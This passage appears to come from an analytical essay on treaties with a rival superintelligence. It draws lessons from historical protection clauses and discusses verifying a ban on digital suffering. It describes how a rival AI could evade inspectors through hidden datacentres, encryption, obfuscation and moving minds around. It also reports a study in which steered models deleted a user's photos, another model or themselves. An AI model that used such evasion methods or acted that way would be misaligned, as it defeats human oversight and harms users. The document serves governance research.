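The rival would know better than the ceding side how much the terms would burden it, and would have a reason to exaggerate. Offering it a painless design would partly test its claims. If the rival rejected a design that worked just as well and still asked for territory, the ceding side would have good reason to suspect extortion.

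Roko instead proposes that a party could stop a computation it objects to by giving up as many resources as the other party is spending on it. Both amounts would be lost, so Roko expects the parties to negotiate rather than use the rule. Cederborg replies that ten people who needed very little could use it to wipe out nine others while giving up almost nothing they needed. In a settlement, a rival with half of all resources and few needs could likewise cancel everything the ceding side ran on its computers, including the minds of people who had moved there. Trading for a clause at least leaves the rival with no power over what humans do.

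If suffering is the rival's only goal, forbidding it would remove all of the territory's value to the rival. In the formula, *c* would be 1, and no share would be large enough to compensate. A rival that also had other goals might still accept a ban, but only if those goals made up more than *s* of what it valued. At a share of 75 percent, suffering would have to account for less than a quarter.

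## How have protective clauses fared when territory changed hands?

How much territory is worth trading for a protective clause depends on how likely the clause is to work. States have put such clauses into treaties for more than three centuries, and the best available evidence of how well they work is what happened to the people they covered. The cases are few, and all involve human rulers and human subjects.

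### Choosing a nationality and leaving

One of the oldest kinds of protective clause lets people leave. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, cites the Treaty of Ryswick of 1697, under which Alsatians who had become French subjects could leave with their property. A treaty between Austria and Russia set the usual pattern in 1815. People who wanted to keep their old nationality had to declare that choice and emigrate by a deadline, and anyone who did only one became a subject of the new ruler permanently. The deadline was one year when France took over Savoy and Nice in 1860, and six years when Prussia took Schleswig in 1864.

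By far the largest number of people used such a clause after France lost Alsace-Lorraine to Germany. The Treaty of Frankfurt of May 1871 let the 1.6 million French nationals who had been born in the territory and lived there stay French if they declared this and moved to France before 1 October 1872. Those who did nothing became German. Nearly 508,000 people declared that they wanted to stay French, including many who already lived elsewhere, but only about 130,000 left the territory, or roughly one in twelve of those living there. (CVCE's *Robert Schuman, un homme des frontières* puts the number who left at 128,000.)

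The option clause left disputes to the two governments, which applied it differently, especially to women and minors, and quarrelled over it until 1914. Still, it mostly worked, partly because it suited Germany. EHNE notes that an option clause also helps a new ruler get rid of the people most hostile to its rule. Nearly a third of the emigrants were between 17 and 21 and wanted to avoid German military service. The urban elite, who had the means to leave, also left in disproportionate numbers. The clause gave no protection to the roughly 1.5 million people who stayed.

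### Upper Silesia

After the First World War, Germany and the new Polish state both claimed Upper Silesia, an industrial region where Poles and Germans lived side by side. The inhabitants voted in March 1921 on which country to join, and the League of Nations then proposed a border through the industrial area. *Mixed Commission for Upper Silesia* (Erpelding, 2017) describes the convention that Germany and Poland signed in May 1922 to make the partition bearable. It had 606 articles, more than any earlier treaty, and required both states to protect the life and liberty of everyone in the region for fifteen years and to give minorities equal civil and political rights. Germans lived on the Polish side of the border and Poles on the German side, so each government had people of its own under the other's rule.

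Individuals could invoke the convention themselves. Petitions from Upper Silesia went automatically and in public before the Council, the League's executive body, which could act on petitions under the League's other minority treaties only if a Council member took them up. People could also complain locally, first to a government Minorities Office and then to Felix Calonder, a former president of Switzerland who headed a Mixed Commission of two Germans and two Poles. Calonder could investigate on the spot and hear witnesses under oath, but he could not give orders. During the negotiations, both governments had refused to let him issue "recommendations", in case the word sounded binding, and allowed him only "advisory opinions".

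Calonder handled more than 3,400 minority cases in fifteen years. In the main procedure, he received 2,283 petitions. The parties settled 1,929 of these, and he wrote formal opinions on only 127, many of which the authorities rejected. The two governments brought 18 complaints against each other, all about trade, land or labour law. By comparison, the League received 950 petitions under all its minority treaties between 1919 and 1939, and 16 reached the Council's agenda. Georges Kaeckenbeeck, who presided over a separate tribunal in Upper Silesia, concluded that international bodies cannot adequately protect the people of a transferred territory if only governments can start proceedings.

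Some of Calonder's opinions closed gaps the drafters had missed. A publicly owned insurance company on the Polish side dismissed several doctors because their Polish was poor. The language rule applied to every doctor, but Calonder held that a rule is discriminatory if in practice it removes the minority. A settlement could similarly appoint someone to interpret a ban on severe suffering as the rival found ways around it. The rival could ignore these rulings, though, as Germany and Poland often ignored Calonder's.

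The two states also argued for years about who belonged to a minority. Many children in Polish Upper Silesia were bilingual. Germany wanted parents to choose whether their children went to German schools, while Poland wanted to classify all of these children as Polish. In 1928, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that membership of a minority was a question of fact, but that the state could not check what parents declared. In 1934, the two states agreed on language tests supervised by the commission. A clause protecting "sentient beings" would invite a similar dispute, and accepting declarations unchecked would not help, because a rival could build workers that declared they felt nothing.

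### The Bernheim petition

The convention's hardest test came when the Nazis took power in Germany. Franz Bernheim, a Jewish employee of a department store in German Upper Silesia, lost his job on 30 April 1933. A month earlier, the store had advertised that its staff was now free of Jews (Karch 2013, *A Jewish "Nature Preserve"*). Bernheim moved to Prague and petitioned the League Council in May. He asked it to declare Germany's anti-Jewish measures void in Upper Silesia, to restore the rights of Jews there and to have them compensated (Jewish Virtual Library, *The Bernheim Petition*). The German representative denied that Bernheim had the right to petition, but three jurists whom the Council consulted disagreed.

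Germany conceded the principle almost at once. According to Hansard (1933), Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, told the British parliament in July that the German representative had assured the Council that German laws could not affect the country's international obligations. The representative had also said that any breaches were mistakes by subordinate officials, which Germany would correct.

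Discrimination continued in practice, and Upper Silesia's Jews petitioned again that year, as JTA's *All Nations Called on to Guarantee Human Political Rights in League Resolution* reported. Calonder settled Bernheim's case and took on 47 more from Jews who had been dismissed. Sixteen got their jobs back, 23 reached settlements and eight got nothing. In August 1934, at Calonder's suggestion, the head of German Upper Silesia proclaimed that German laws discriminating against "non-Aryans" would have no force there, whether passed since April 1933 or in future. The authorities also acted against boycotts of Jewish shops and against the antisemitic paper *Der Stürmer*. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which banned marriages between Jews and other Germans, did not apply in Upper Silesia, according to JTA's *Nuremberg Laws Not to Be Applied in Upper Silesia* (1935). Karch mentions a couple who met resistance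 that year and were allowed to marry after they petitioned.

It is surprising that the Nazi government complied at all. League pressure can only be part of the explanation, because Germany left the League in October 1933, ten months before the proclamation, and its departure closed off appeals from Calonder to the Council. Germany also had to consider the Germans in Polish Upper Silesia, because Poland could have torn up the convention if Germany had done so. Karch reports estimates that between 250,000 and 370,000 people there considered themselves German, and the German minority had filed about 70 percent of the petitions in Calonder's main procedure. Compliance was also a small concession, since the 1933 census counted only 9,228 Jews in the region, a small fraction of those in Germany.

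The protection ended on schedule on 15 July 1937. The League had planned it as a transitional arrangement, and attempts to renew it failed. At the closing ceremony, Calonder could only commend the minorities to the generosity of "their great and powerful States". The racial laws then came into force, and a Jewish information office reported what it called pogrom-like attacks. More than a thousand Jews with Polish citizenship kept better rights than German Jews for another year because the Polish consul spoke up for them, but Germany expelled them in October 1938.

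Kaeckenbeeck called the convention a partial success, because its purpose had only been to keep a period of readjustment peaceful and legal. Marek Korowicz, who had run Poland's Minorities Office, thought that it failed to protect minorities and that moving them to their own national states would have been better, however painful. The convention gave the Jews of German Upper Silesia four years in which many could still earn a living and prepare to emigrate.

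### Åland and the other League guarantees

The Upper Silesian convention belonged to a larger system of minority protections. Jansson (2020), in *The implementation of an international Decision at the Local Level*, explains that the victorious powers made Poland sign a minority treaty in June 1919 and used it as a model for others. At the system's peak, sixteen states, nearly all in central and eastern Europe, had obligations to their minorities under the League's supervision. These states resented duties that Britain and France did not share. In 1934, Poland announced that it would stop cooperating with the League on minorities until the same rules applied to everyone, and the system never recovered. A protective clause that bound only the rival could cause the same resentment, or at least give the rival the same excuse.

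The League also oversaw self-governing territories for minorities in Danzig, Memel and Ruthenia, and none of these arrangements outlived it. *Legal situation of the Jewish minority*, which compares Upper Silesia with Danzig and the Saar, another territory under League influence, finds that Jews petitioned often but with little effect. Erpelding judges Upper Silesia less harshly. Both can be right, because the petitions got some people their jobs back but did not change what happened after 1937.

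The protections for the Åland Islands are the only part of the League's system that survives. The islands lie between Sweden and Finland, and in 1920 nearly all of their roughly 20,000 inhabitants spoke Swedish. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders asked to rejoin Sweden in a petition with more than 7,000 signatures. In 1921, the League Council gave the islands to Finland on condition that it preserve Swedish in the schools, help islanders keep the land in local hands, limit newcomers' voting rights and appoint a governor whom the islanders trusted. If the islands' assembly thought Finland was breaking these terms, it could appeal to the Council, but only through the Finnish government. Ten states also signed a convention to keep the islands neutral and unfortified.

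For decades, the Åland islanders did not consider their autonomy a success, though it is now a standard example of successful conflict resolution. They had wanted reunion with Sweden instead. The Swedish and Finnish negotiators had used the terms "base tax" and "legal domicile" without noticing that each country understood them differently, and both misunderstandings hurt the islanders. As a result, newcomers who had lived on the islands for less than a year could buy land. The assembly asked Finland throughout the 1920s to require five years' residence, but Finland refused because the text did not mention it. Finland gave in only in 1939, when it wanted the islanders to accept military service. Until 1951, the Finnish president also struck down nearly a fifth of the assembly's laws.

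Jansson argues that the arrangement survived because of the politics around it, not its design. Sweden and Finland did not want to fight each other. When they agreed in 1938 to put military defences on the islands, the Soviet Union blocked the plan through the League Council for its own security. The islanders were too few to overturn the settlement. Jansson makes a good case, but one feature of the design probably helped. Finland could not change the guarantees without the assembly's consent, so the islanders kept their legal protection after the League, its international guarantor, disappeared. Finland.fi describes the islands' present power over changes to the division of authority as a veto.

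### Hong Kong

Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong in December 1984, and Britain handed the territory over in 1997. China promised that for fifty years Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy, its own legislature and independent courts, and freedoms of speech, the press, assembly and association. The Declaration is a binding treaty, and both governments registered it with the United Nations. A joint liaison group met until the end of 1999, but there was no procedure for individual petitions and no arbitrator. Green Bean Media's *40th anniversary of the Joint Declaration, so what?* quotes the last governor, Chris Patten, who wrote that many people in Hong Kong recognised at the time that the lack of arbitration was a weakness.

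British officials also knew they would have no good remedy if China broke the agreement. The FCO's *Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong* (1992) noted that Britain could then treat it as void, but that this would be "of little practical value" once China had resumed sovereignty. The International Court of Justice could not hear a case because China had not accepted its jurisdiction. Britain could in theory complain to the Security Council, but China has a veto there.

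For over two decades, Hong Kong kept much of what China had promised. After large protests in 2019, China imposed a National Security Law in 2020. It rewrote the electoral rules in 2021, so the public now elects only 20 of the legislature's 90 members and a committee vets every candidate. The UK government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026) records 69 further national security arrests in 2025. That December, the largest pro-democracy party voted to disband, and a court convicted Jimmy Lai, the founder of the newspaper *Apple Daily*, of colluding with foreign forces and publishing seditious material. He received a 20-year sentence and has chosen not to appeal, according to Hong Kong's Information Services Department (2026).

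The promise has not failed completely. The UK government finds no sign of political interference in ordinary civil, commercial and criminal cases, and in 2025 Hong Kong's legislature voted down a government bill on same-sex partnerships by 71 to 14. But what counts as an ordinary case is changing. Hong Kong Watch (2026), a campaign group, reports that since June 2026 the chief executive has been able to certify any criminal case as a matter of national security. A clause can lose its force if the ruler decides when its exceptions apply.

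Britain has considered China in breach of the Sino-British Joint Declaration since 2021, and repeated this in November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Sino-British Joint Declaration*, 2026). Hong Kong's government disputes this, and no court can settle the disagreement. The government says that the law still protects residents' rights, that these rights were never absolute, and that Britain has had no "right of supervision" since the handover (HKSAR Government, 2026).

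Britain could, however, let people in. In January 2021, it opened a visa route for Hong Kong residents with British National (Overseas) status and their families. The Migration Observatory's *Hong Kong BNOs living in the UK* puts the number of status holders who moved between 2021 and 2025 at 160,000, and SCMP reports that about 5.4 million residents were eligible. So about 3 percent left, a smaller share than in Alsace-Lorraine, though residents had no deadline and could wait to see how things went. Britain did not need China's agreement to offer the visas. A ceding side could likewise open its own border at any time, but this would help only if the rival let people reach it.

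### What separated the cases

| Case | Who could complain | Who could enforce | Did each side have people under the other's rule? | Expiry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsace-Lorraine, 1871 | The two governments | The two governments | No | October 1872 | About 130,000 left |
| Upper Silesia, 1922 | Any member of a minority | League Council, by pressure | Yes | July 1937 | Held unevenly until expiry |
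| League minority treaties, from 1919 | Anyone, if a Council member took up the case | League Council | In some cases | None | Collapsed in the 1930s |
| Åland, 1921 | The islands' assembly, through Finland | League Council, while it existed | No | None | Still in force |
| Hong Kong, 1984 | Britain | Nobody | No | 2047 | In breach since 2021, according to Britain |

A right of petition seems to have helped most when someone nearby had to respond. People across eastern Europe could petition the League of Nations, but only those in Upper Silesia had an official nearby who could question witnesses and call the local authorities. Even there, the petitions worked because Germany had a reason to take them seriously.

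Each government had people living on the other side of the border, which gave it a reason to keep its word but also tempted it to retaliate. After both states obstructed minority theatre performances, Calonder had to rule that neither could use the other's breach to excuse its own. A ceding side would find it hard to set up a similar arrangement. If copies of the rival lived in its territory and could suffer, threatening them would mean threatening the kind of cruelty that the clause was meant to prevent. The ceding side would do better to hold property that the rival valued.

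Expiry dates matter less than they seem to. The Nazis knew when the Upper Silesian convention would expire, which may have made them more willing to comply until then. But China imposed the National Security Law on Hong Kong 27 years before its promise was due to expire.

The clearest pattern in these five cases is that clauses held when they placed little burden on the ruler. Germany was glad to see hostile Alsatians leave. Finland had to tolerate Swedish schools on some small islands, and Germany had to postpone the persecution of some 9,000 people. By contrast, China saw a threat to its control over Hong Kong, a city of 7.5 million. Five cases cannot prove much, but the pattern affects the earlier calculation of what a clause is worth, which treated the burden on the rival, *c*, and the chance of success, *q*, as independent. If *q* falls as *c* rises, burdensome clauses are a worse deal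 than the formula suggests, and it is even more useful to make compliance easier, for example by giving the rival a design for workers that feel no pain.

### Where a superintelligence would differ

Germany in 1933 still cared what other governments thought of it and needed to trade with them. A rival that could make everything it wanted inside its own territory would need trade and a good reputation only with a ceding side that still had something to offer it.

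These rulers also worked through human officials. Germany could blame its breaches on subordinates, and Calonder could persuade those subordinates to reinstate a clerk or a doctor. A single mind that ran a whole territory could not plausibly blame anyone else, so responsibility would be easier to assign, but the inhabitants would have no sympathetic official to turn to.

A superintelligence might be a better partner in one respect. Germany was a democracy when it signed the convention in 1922, and the danger came from a change of government. A rival that protected its goals from change would be less likely to become a different kind of ruler. But it could still become stronger, as China did between 1984 and 2020, and decide that it no longer needed to keep its promise.

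A settlement might also have to last far longer than any of these treaties. Åland's guarantees are 105 years old, about 1 percent of ten thousand years. If a clause has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk would have to be below 0.07 percent. If most of the minds at stake come into existence centuries after the signing, a clause that works as well as Åland's might still protect very few of them.

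The people in all these cases could also speak for themselves. Bernheim could take a train to Prague and describe what had happened to him. Others were too frightened or knew too little about the law, so Calonder let minority associations complain on their behalf. Animals and many digital workers would always need such a representative. The rival could keep representatives out, or it could build millions of minds that made trivial complaints, so that real ones were missed. The League Council struggled to handle even the petitions it received from Upper Silesia about insults and school places.

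## Could anyone tell whether suffering was taking place?

The officials in Upper Silesia could check a petition by questioning witnesses. Inspectors could check on people and most animals in ceded territory similarly, by talking to the people, looking for injuries and counting the dead. A digital mind has no body, and its distress might show up only as a pattern of numbers in a computer's memory. To find it, the ceding side would have to know what the rival's computers were doing and whether any of those computations involved suffering. Engineers who want to verify AI treaties between states have made some progress on the first question. Telling whether a computation suffers is a problem for philosophers and neuroscientists, and it would be hard even for an inspector who could read every program and number in memory.

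### Access, Monitor, Prevent

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley think that an inspector using current methods would learn almost nothing about suffering. Nobody can see an experience by looking at a circuit or a neuron. Experts disagree too much about consciousness to give the inspector a theory to apply. Behaviour is unreliable too, since people sometimes suffer without showing it. Saad and Bradley therefore propose a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent, which would allow only those advanced digital minds whose experiences we can infer from our own.

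The inference comes from David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks). Suppose you are looking at a red apple while surgeons replace your neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that do exactly the same job, until your whole brain is silicon. If the silicon brain saw the apple as green, the colour must have changed between two stages that differ by no more than a tenth of the brain. The surgeons could install both versions of that tenth and flip a switch between them, making the apple look red, then green, then red again. But the switch would not change how your brain functioned, so you would still say that nothing had happened. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a large change in their own experience, so they conclude that the silicon brain's experiences would be much like yours.

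A digital mind passes the test if a series of small replacements, none of which changes how the system functions, could turn a normal human brain into that mind. Nobody has to carry out the replacements. No one may create a mind until it passes, which is how the strategy secures access to its experiences. Its operators must then monitor it for the internal states and behaviour that accompany suffering in humans, and prevent those states from occurring. The monitoring is necessary because any conscious mind similar enough to a human to pass can also suffer like one.

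The argument's weak point is that noticing is itself something the brain does, so a switch that left every brain function unchanged would keep you from noticing any change in your experience. The fact that you reported no change would then be poor evidence that your experience had stayed the same. Saad and Bradley need the further premise that people's experiences and their beliefs about those experiences cannot differ this much. They defend it by saying that it would otherwise be very lucky that evolution produced minds in which the two match. That seems reasonable to me, but their argument conflicts with integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects inside a system, not to the function the system performs.

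The strategy also rules out most ways of building AI. Neither programs that follow hand-written rules nor machine learning systems are organised like brains, so almost the only minds it allows are whole brain emulations, which copy a scanned brain in software. In a settlement, this would forbid nearly every worker that an efficient rival might design, and probably the rival itself. A rival that complied would have to staff its territory with copies of human brains. These workers would resemble the beings we know can suffer, which is an odd result for a clause against suffering, but inspectors would know what to look for.

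Saad and Bradley consider several ways to loosen the rule. Engineers might give emulations something like pain asymbolia, a condition in which some people feel pain but do not find it unpleasant. They might also shift the scale of feeling upwards, so that even the worst stimulus was mildly pleasant. Or they could treat each approved mind as the starting point for the next, adding perhaps 1 percent more memory each time. After 1,000 rounds, the final mind would have about 21,000 times as much memory as the first. Saad and Bradley accept that each round weakens the inference from human experience, but don't know by how much.

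### Lists of indicators

Other researchers look for features that theories of consciousness associate with experience. Patrick Butlin and colleagues published an influential list of these features in 2023 and returned to the subject in 2025. According to *When Should We Protect AI?*, the 2023 list has fourteen indicators drawn from five theories. One of those theories, global workspace theory, holds that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, so an inspector would look for a similar broadcast in an AI. Butlin and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Many biologists and philosophers reject that assumption.

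*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 13 different views of consciousness instead of choosing one. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, and the model calculates what their answers imply under each view. It then averages the results, giving more weight to the views that experts find more plausible. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and strongly in favour of it in chickens.

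*From cacophony to hierarchy* sorts 37 indicators of consciousness into five levels, from outward behaviour through computation to the way a living body keeps itself alive. Its results depend heavily on the assumptions. With equal weight on every level, a generous reading of the evidence about current language models gives a 40 percent probability of consciousness, and a sceptical reading gives 0.5 percent. Under the generous reading, the figure rises to 79 percent if behaviour and computation get the most weight, and falls to 10 percent if bodies and environments do. These figures are illustrative, not measurements, but a treaty that relied on such a score would in effect depend on the philosophical assumptions of the people who drafted its scoring rules.

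One of the five levels is the physical causes and effects inside the hardware. On theories that treat this level as critical, a program might be conscious on one type of chip and not on another. Inspectors would then have to understand the rival's chips as well as its software.

### Looking for pain itself

An inspector could set consciousness aside, as McClelland suggests, and look for states that work like pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tried this on 25 language models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They wrote 200 sentences, half about physical pain, grief, humiliation and similar experiences, and half about things easily confused with pain, such as fear or the feel of a heavy blanket. For each model, they subtracted the average internal activity for the second half from the average for the first to get a "pain direction". Activity along this direction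 rose when someone in a conversation attacked the model, but not when a user described their own suffering.

Tagliabue and colleagues then added the direction to several models and offered them buttons. Between 51 and 94 percent of the time, the models chose to delete a user's photos, another model or themselves. Without the added direction, they did so at most 5 percent of the time. They pressed the harmful buttons even with no promise of relief. An animal in pain usually tries to make the pain stop, so this behavior doesn't quite fit pain. Tagliabue and colleagues think the direction mostly disrupts the models' avoidance of harm.

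*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three other studies with similar aims. In one, researchers at Anthropic found 171 patterns in a model that correspond to different emotions and influence what it does. But the model used the same patterns for its own emotions, a user's and a story character's. In another, researchers gave models transcripts of conversations, formatted as if the models had taken part, and asked which had made them happier. But a model could answer by judging which conversation sounded more pleasant. Williams concludes that none of these studies can yet distinguish a good or bad feeling from a preference, a judgement or role-play.

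These methods would be harder to use in ceded territory. They rely on models that learned from human writing, and the pain direction came from sentences about human pain. A rival's workers might never have encountered human language. McClelland adds that a test for bad feelings might have to cause them. Inspectors who used such a test on a new kind of worker could themselves break a ban on suffering.

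### Minds that fit no list

All these indicators come from research on humans and other animals. Even for today's AI, nobody knows which details of the human case are essential. An indicator defined strictly might exclude every mind unlike ours, while one defined loosely might include a thermostat. Murray Shanahan, in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), imagines an entity whose behaviour is as complex as that of a human society but completely inscrutable to us. It might have experiences that no human concept fits, or no experiences at all. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) is pessimistic enough about such cases to recommend working on more tractable questions.

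A superintelligence could search through far more possible minds than evolution ever tried. If a treaty forbade workers with certain indicators of suffering, the rival would look for equally productive workers without them. Some of those workers would not suffer, but others might suffer in a way that the indicators missed. This could happen without the rival intending it, because it would be selecting minds only for productivity and for passing the test.

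When a chatbot says it is in pain, the most likely explanation is that it learned to say so from human writing. If a worker with no access to human writing invented a way to describe something like pain, its report would give an inspector much stronger evidence. But a rival would have little reason to build workers that could describe their feelings, and could easily teach them to say they were fine.

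The ceding side could also rely on a theory of suffering instead of a list. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes Metzinger's view that suffering has four necessary conditions. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself as the one having the experience, feel the experience as bad, and be unable to recognise the experience as a mere representation. If Metzinger is right, reliably removing any one condition would prevent suffering, and the rival could choose whichever was easiest to remove. Inspectors would need to establish the absence of only one condition, though they would still have to recognise a self-model in an alien mind.

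An aligned superintelligence might understand consciousness far better than anyone does now, but it might still be unable to tell whether a digital mind was suffering. It would need evidence, and there is no digital mind whose experiences we already know that it could use to calibrate a test. It could replace a volunteer's neurons with chips and ask how the volunteer felt, but, as the dancing qualia argument assumes, the volunteer would give the same answers whatever had happened to their experience.

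### What are the rival's computers doing?

Even a perfect test for suffering would miss any minds the rival hid from inspectors. States face a similar problem with agreements about AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that whether such an agreement is politically possible can depend on whether the parties can verify compliance.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared computations took place as described, check that the programs have the properties the agreement requires, account for all the computing at known datacentres, and make sure there are no secret ones. A test for suffering would belong to the second task. Baker and colleagues warn that a state can satisfy a technical rule without achieving the rule's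 purpose, and indicators of suffering raise the same difficulty.

Many proposals begin with counting chips. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each one as it leaves the factory and follow it to a datacentre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests placing cameras and human inspectors in the factories and interviewing employees. A rival that designed its own hardware would undermine this approach, because it could build a secret factory. Security features that record what each chip does would be no more reliable, because the rival could design its chips to falsify the record.

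Baker and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, which costs little and needs little new technology. This works only if someone at the datacentre is willing to talk, whether from conscience or resentment. A rival might employ no humans, and it could design its workers to be loyal. The suffering minds themselves would be the best witnesses, if they had any way to send a message.

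Devices built by the ceding side are more promising. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a datacentre as a series of hashes, short codes that change if the data change. The datacentre's operator must later show that the computations it declared would have produced exactly that traffic. Inspectors don't have to trust the operator's processors, so the method could in principle work on hardware of any design. But it does not help inspectors find secret datacentres, and a mind that suffered without sending or receiving data would leave little trace in the traffic.

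Computers also use electricity and give off heat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates whether the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip can confirm what the chip is doing. The measurements include cases where someone secretly trains a model while claiming only to run one. On unfamiliar hardware, inspectors would not know what pattern to expect, and they could underestimate how much computing the rival got from each watt. But even a superintelligence needs energy to compute, so inspectors could use a datacentre's total power to estimate a rough upper limit on the computing inside. Satellites could also look for waste heat from secret sites, though a rival might bury them or build them near a volcano.

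Inspectors can also visit in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers this possible now and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines visits with cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. The main drawback of visits is the labour involved. An aligned superintelligence could remove that limit by sending millions of robotic inspectors, but the rival might see them as an invasion. In space, inspectors would have to be stationed in advance, because a team sent in response to a suspicious signal could arrive centuries late.

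### Encrypted minds

A rival could admit inspectors to a datacentre and still conceal what it was running. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Inspectors monitoring every wire would see only numbers that looked random, so they could not search for a pain direction or a global workspace. If the right computations are enough for consciousness, an encrypted mind could probably suffer just as much as it would unencrypted.

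This kind of encryption currently makes computation thousands of times slower or worse. If the slowdown were still a factor of 10,000, the energy that could support 10,000 unencrypted minds would support only one encrypted mind, making encryption a poor way to run a large workforce in secret. But a superintelligence might find a more efficient method, or disguise one program as another without formal encryption, for example by making a labour force look like a weather forecast. Baker and colleagues list identifying a program "despite any potential obfuscation" as an unsolved problem, even for chips whose basic software inspectors can verify.

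The treaty could forbid any computation that inspectors cannot read. The rival could reasonably object, because the same computers might hold its military plans, and the ceding side would not want to expose its own. Alternatively, the rival could keep its programs private if it supplied a mathematical proof that they never entered certain forbidden states. Checking such a proof by computer does not require understanding the program, and some forms of proof reveal nothing except that the claim is true. The rival would then be responsible for showing that it had complied. This approach would still require a precise definition of the forbidden states, and proofs about declared programs would not reveal undeclared ones.

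### How much could inspectors miss?

The forum estimate mentioned earlier, about 31,500 minds per football field of solar panels, suggests how small a violation could be. In full sun, the field would generate about 1.4 megawatts, or 45 watts per mind. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so the estimate assumes computers somewhat less efficient than brains. At 45 watts per mind, a one-gigawatt datacentre, a size companies are already building, could hold 22 million minds, and a shipping container drawing one megawatt could hold 22,000.

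Suppose that the rival has 10,000 datacentres of one gigawatt, and that inspectors visit 1 percent of them at random and recognise suffering whenever they see it. If *k* sites break the rules, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.99^*k*.

The chance of detection is over 99 percent with 500 violating sites, about even with 69, and just under 10 percent with 10. Ten sites would have only a thousandth of the rival's computing power, but they could hold 220 million minds, about two thirds of the population of the United States. The rival would almost certainly be caught if it made nearly all its workers suffer, but probably not if it confined the suffering to a few sites.

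The rival could also try to put everything in one enormous site, which a random choice of sites would usually miss. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing sites in proportion to the power they use. If one site used 5 percent of all the power, 100 choices would include it more than 99 percent of the time. This method wouldn't help if the rival used ten sites of ordinary size instead.

Repeated visits help. If inspectors chose a new 1 percent every month, their chance of finding one of the ten sites would rise to 70 percent after a year and to more than 99 percent after five. This assumes that the violations stay where they are. A state cannot easily move a uranium plant when inspectors arrive, but a rival could pause a million minds, delete them, or send them elsewhere as data within seconds. Delay would also harm the victims more than it would harm humans, because a mind running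 a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through 83 years between monthly visits.

If the test for suffering recognises only one violation in ten, the chance that 100 inspections will detect any of 500 violating sites among 10,000 falls from over 99 percent to 39 percent. False alarms might be an even greater problem. Suppose the test never misses suffering but wrongly reports it at 5 percent of sites where there is none. If ten of the 10,000 sites are in violation, 100 inspections would produce an average of about five false alarms and 0.1 real detections, so only about one alarm in fifty would be genuine. The ceding side could destroy the settlement without cause if it treated every alarm as a breach, but ignoring the alarms would make the inspections useless.

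### Forbidding whole classes of computation

The ceding side could avoid some of these problems by forbidding something easier to recognise than suffering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, takes this approach to dangerous AI. Its proposed treaty would limit computing power, so inspectors would not have to judge whether an AI is dangerous. It would ban training any AI with more than 10^24 calculations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

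Under the agreement's full text (2025), if inspectors could not tell whether chips were doing something forbidden, the owner would have to switch them off. It compares this to the rule that American slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present. The same rule in a settlement would remove much of the benefit of encryption, because an unreadable computation would be a breach whether or not it contained a suffering mind. Inspectors can also check whether a chip is on much more easily than they can check whether a mind running on it is suffering.

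But a limit on size would still allow suffering at sites below it. By Carlsmith's estimate, matching a human brain probably takes no more than about 10^15 calculations per second, roughly the capacity of one H100. Sixteen H100s could then run 16 human-like minds, or many more small-animal minds, without anyone watching. A million such sites could hold 16 million people's worth of suffering. The ceding side would need a much lower limit than Scher and colleagues propose, or a ban on suffering that also covered small sites.

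Scher and colleagues accept that their broad ban would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and risking the exposure of secrets. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these would let people do more with less hardware. A rival superintelligence would lose far more from a broad ban, because it might want the territory mainly for computing.

The earlier formula for the value of a clause can be used to compare a narrow ban with a broad one. Suppose that the rival would take a quarter of the resources without a clause, and that each unit it holds is as bad as a unit of the ceding side's territory is good. Suppose also that a ban on suffering would reduce the value of the rival's share by 2 percent but have only a 10 percent chance of working, because it is hard to check, while a ban on most large computations would reduce that value by 40 percent and have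 a 90 percent chance of working. Compensating the rival would raise its share to about 25.5 percent for the ban on suffering and to about 42 percent for the broad ban.

On a scale where holding everything is worth 1 to the ceding side, it gets 0.50 with no clause, 0.52 with the ban on suffering and 0.54 with the broad ban. These differences are small, and the broad ban would not be worth seeking if the rival lost more than 45 percent under it. If each unit the rival holds is four times as bad, the three figures become −0.25, −0.17 and 0.42. The worse the suffering would be, the more the ceding side should give up for a rule that it can check. The historical cases are a reason for caution, because a rival that loses 40 percent under a ban also has a much stronger reason to cheat.

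An easier possibility is to approve particular designs. The ceding side could study a few kinds of worker without a deadline, perhaps including the painless ones it had invented, and the rival could then run any number of copies of the approved designs. Inspectors would only have to compare each running program with an approved copy, much as some proposals for nuclear disarmament would compare a warhead with a known example. The ceding side would need a theory of consciousness to approve a design, but inspectors would not need one at the datacentre. The approval would have to cover how the rival used the workers as well as how it built them, since the same mind might be content in one task and miserable in another. The rival would also need new approval each time it wanted to improve a worker.

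## What could be done if the rival broke the terms?

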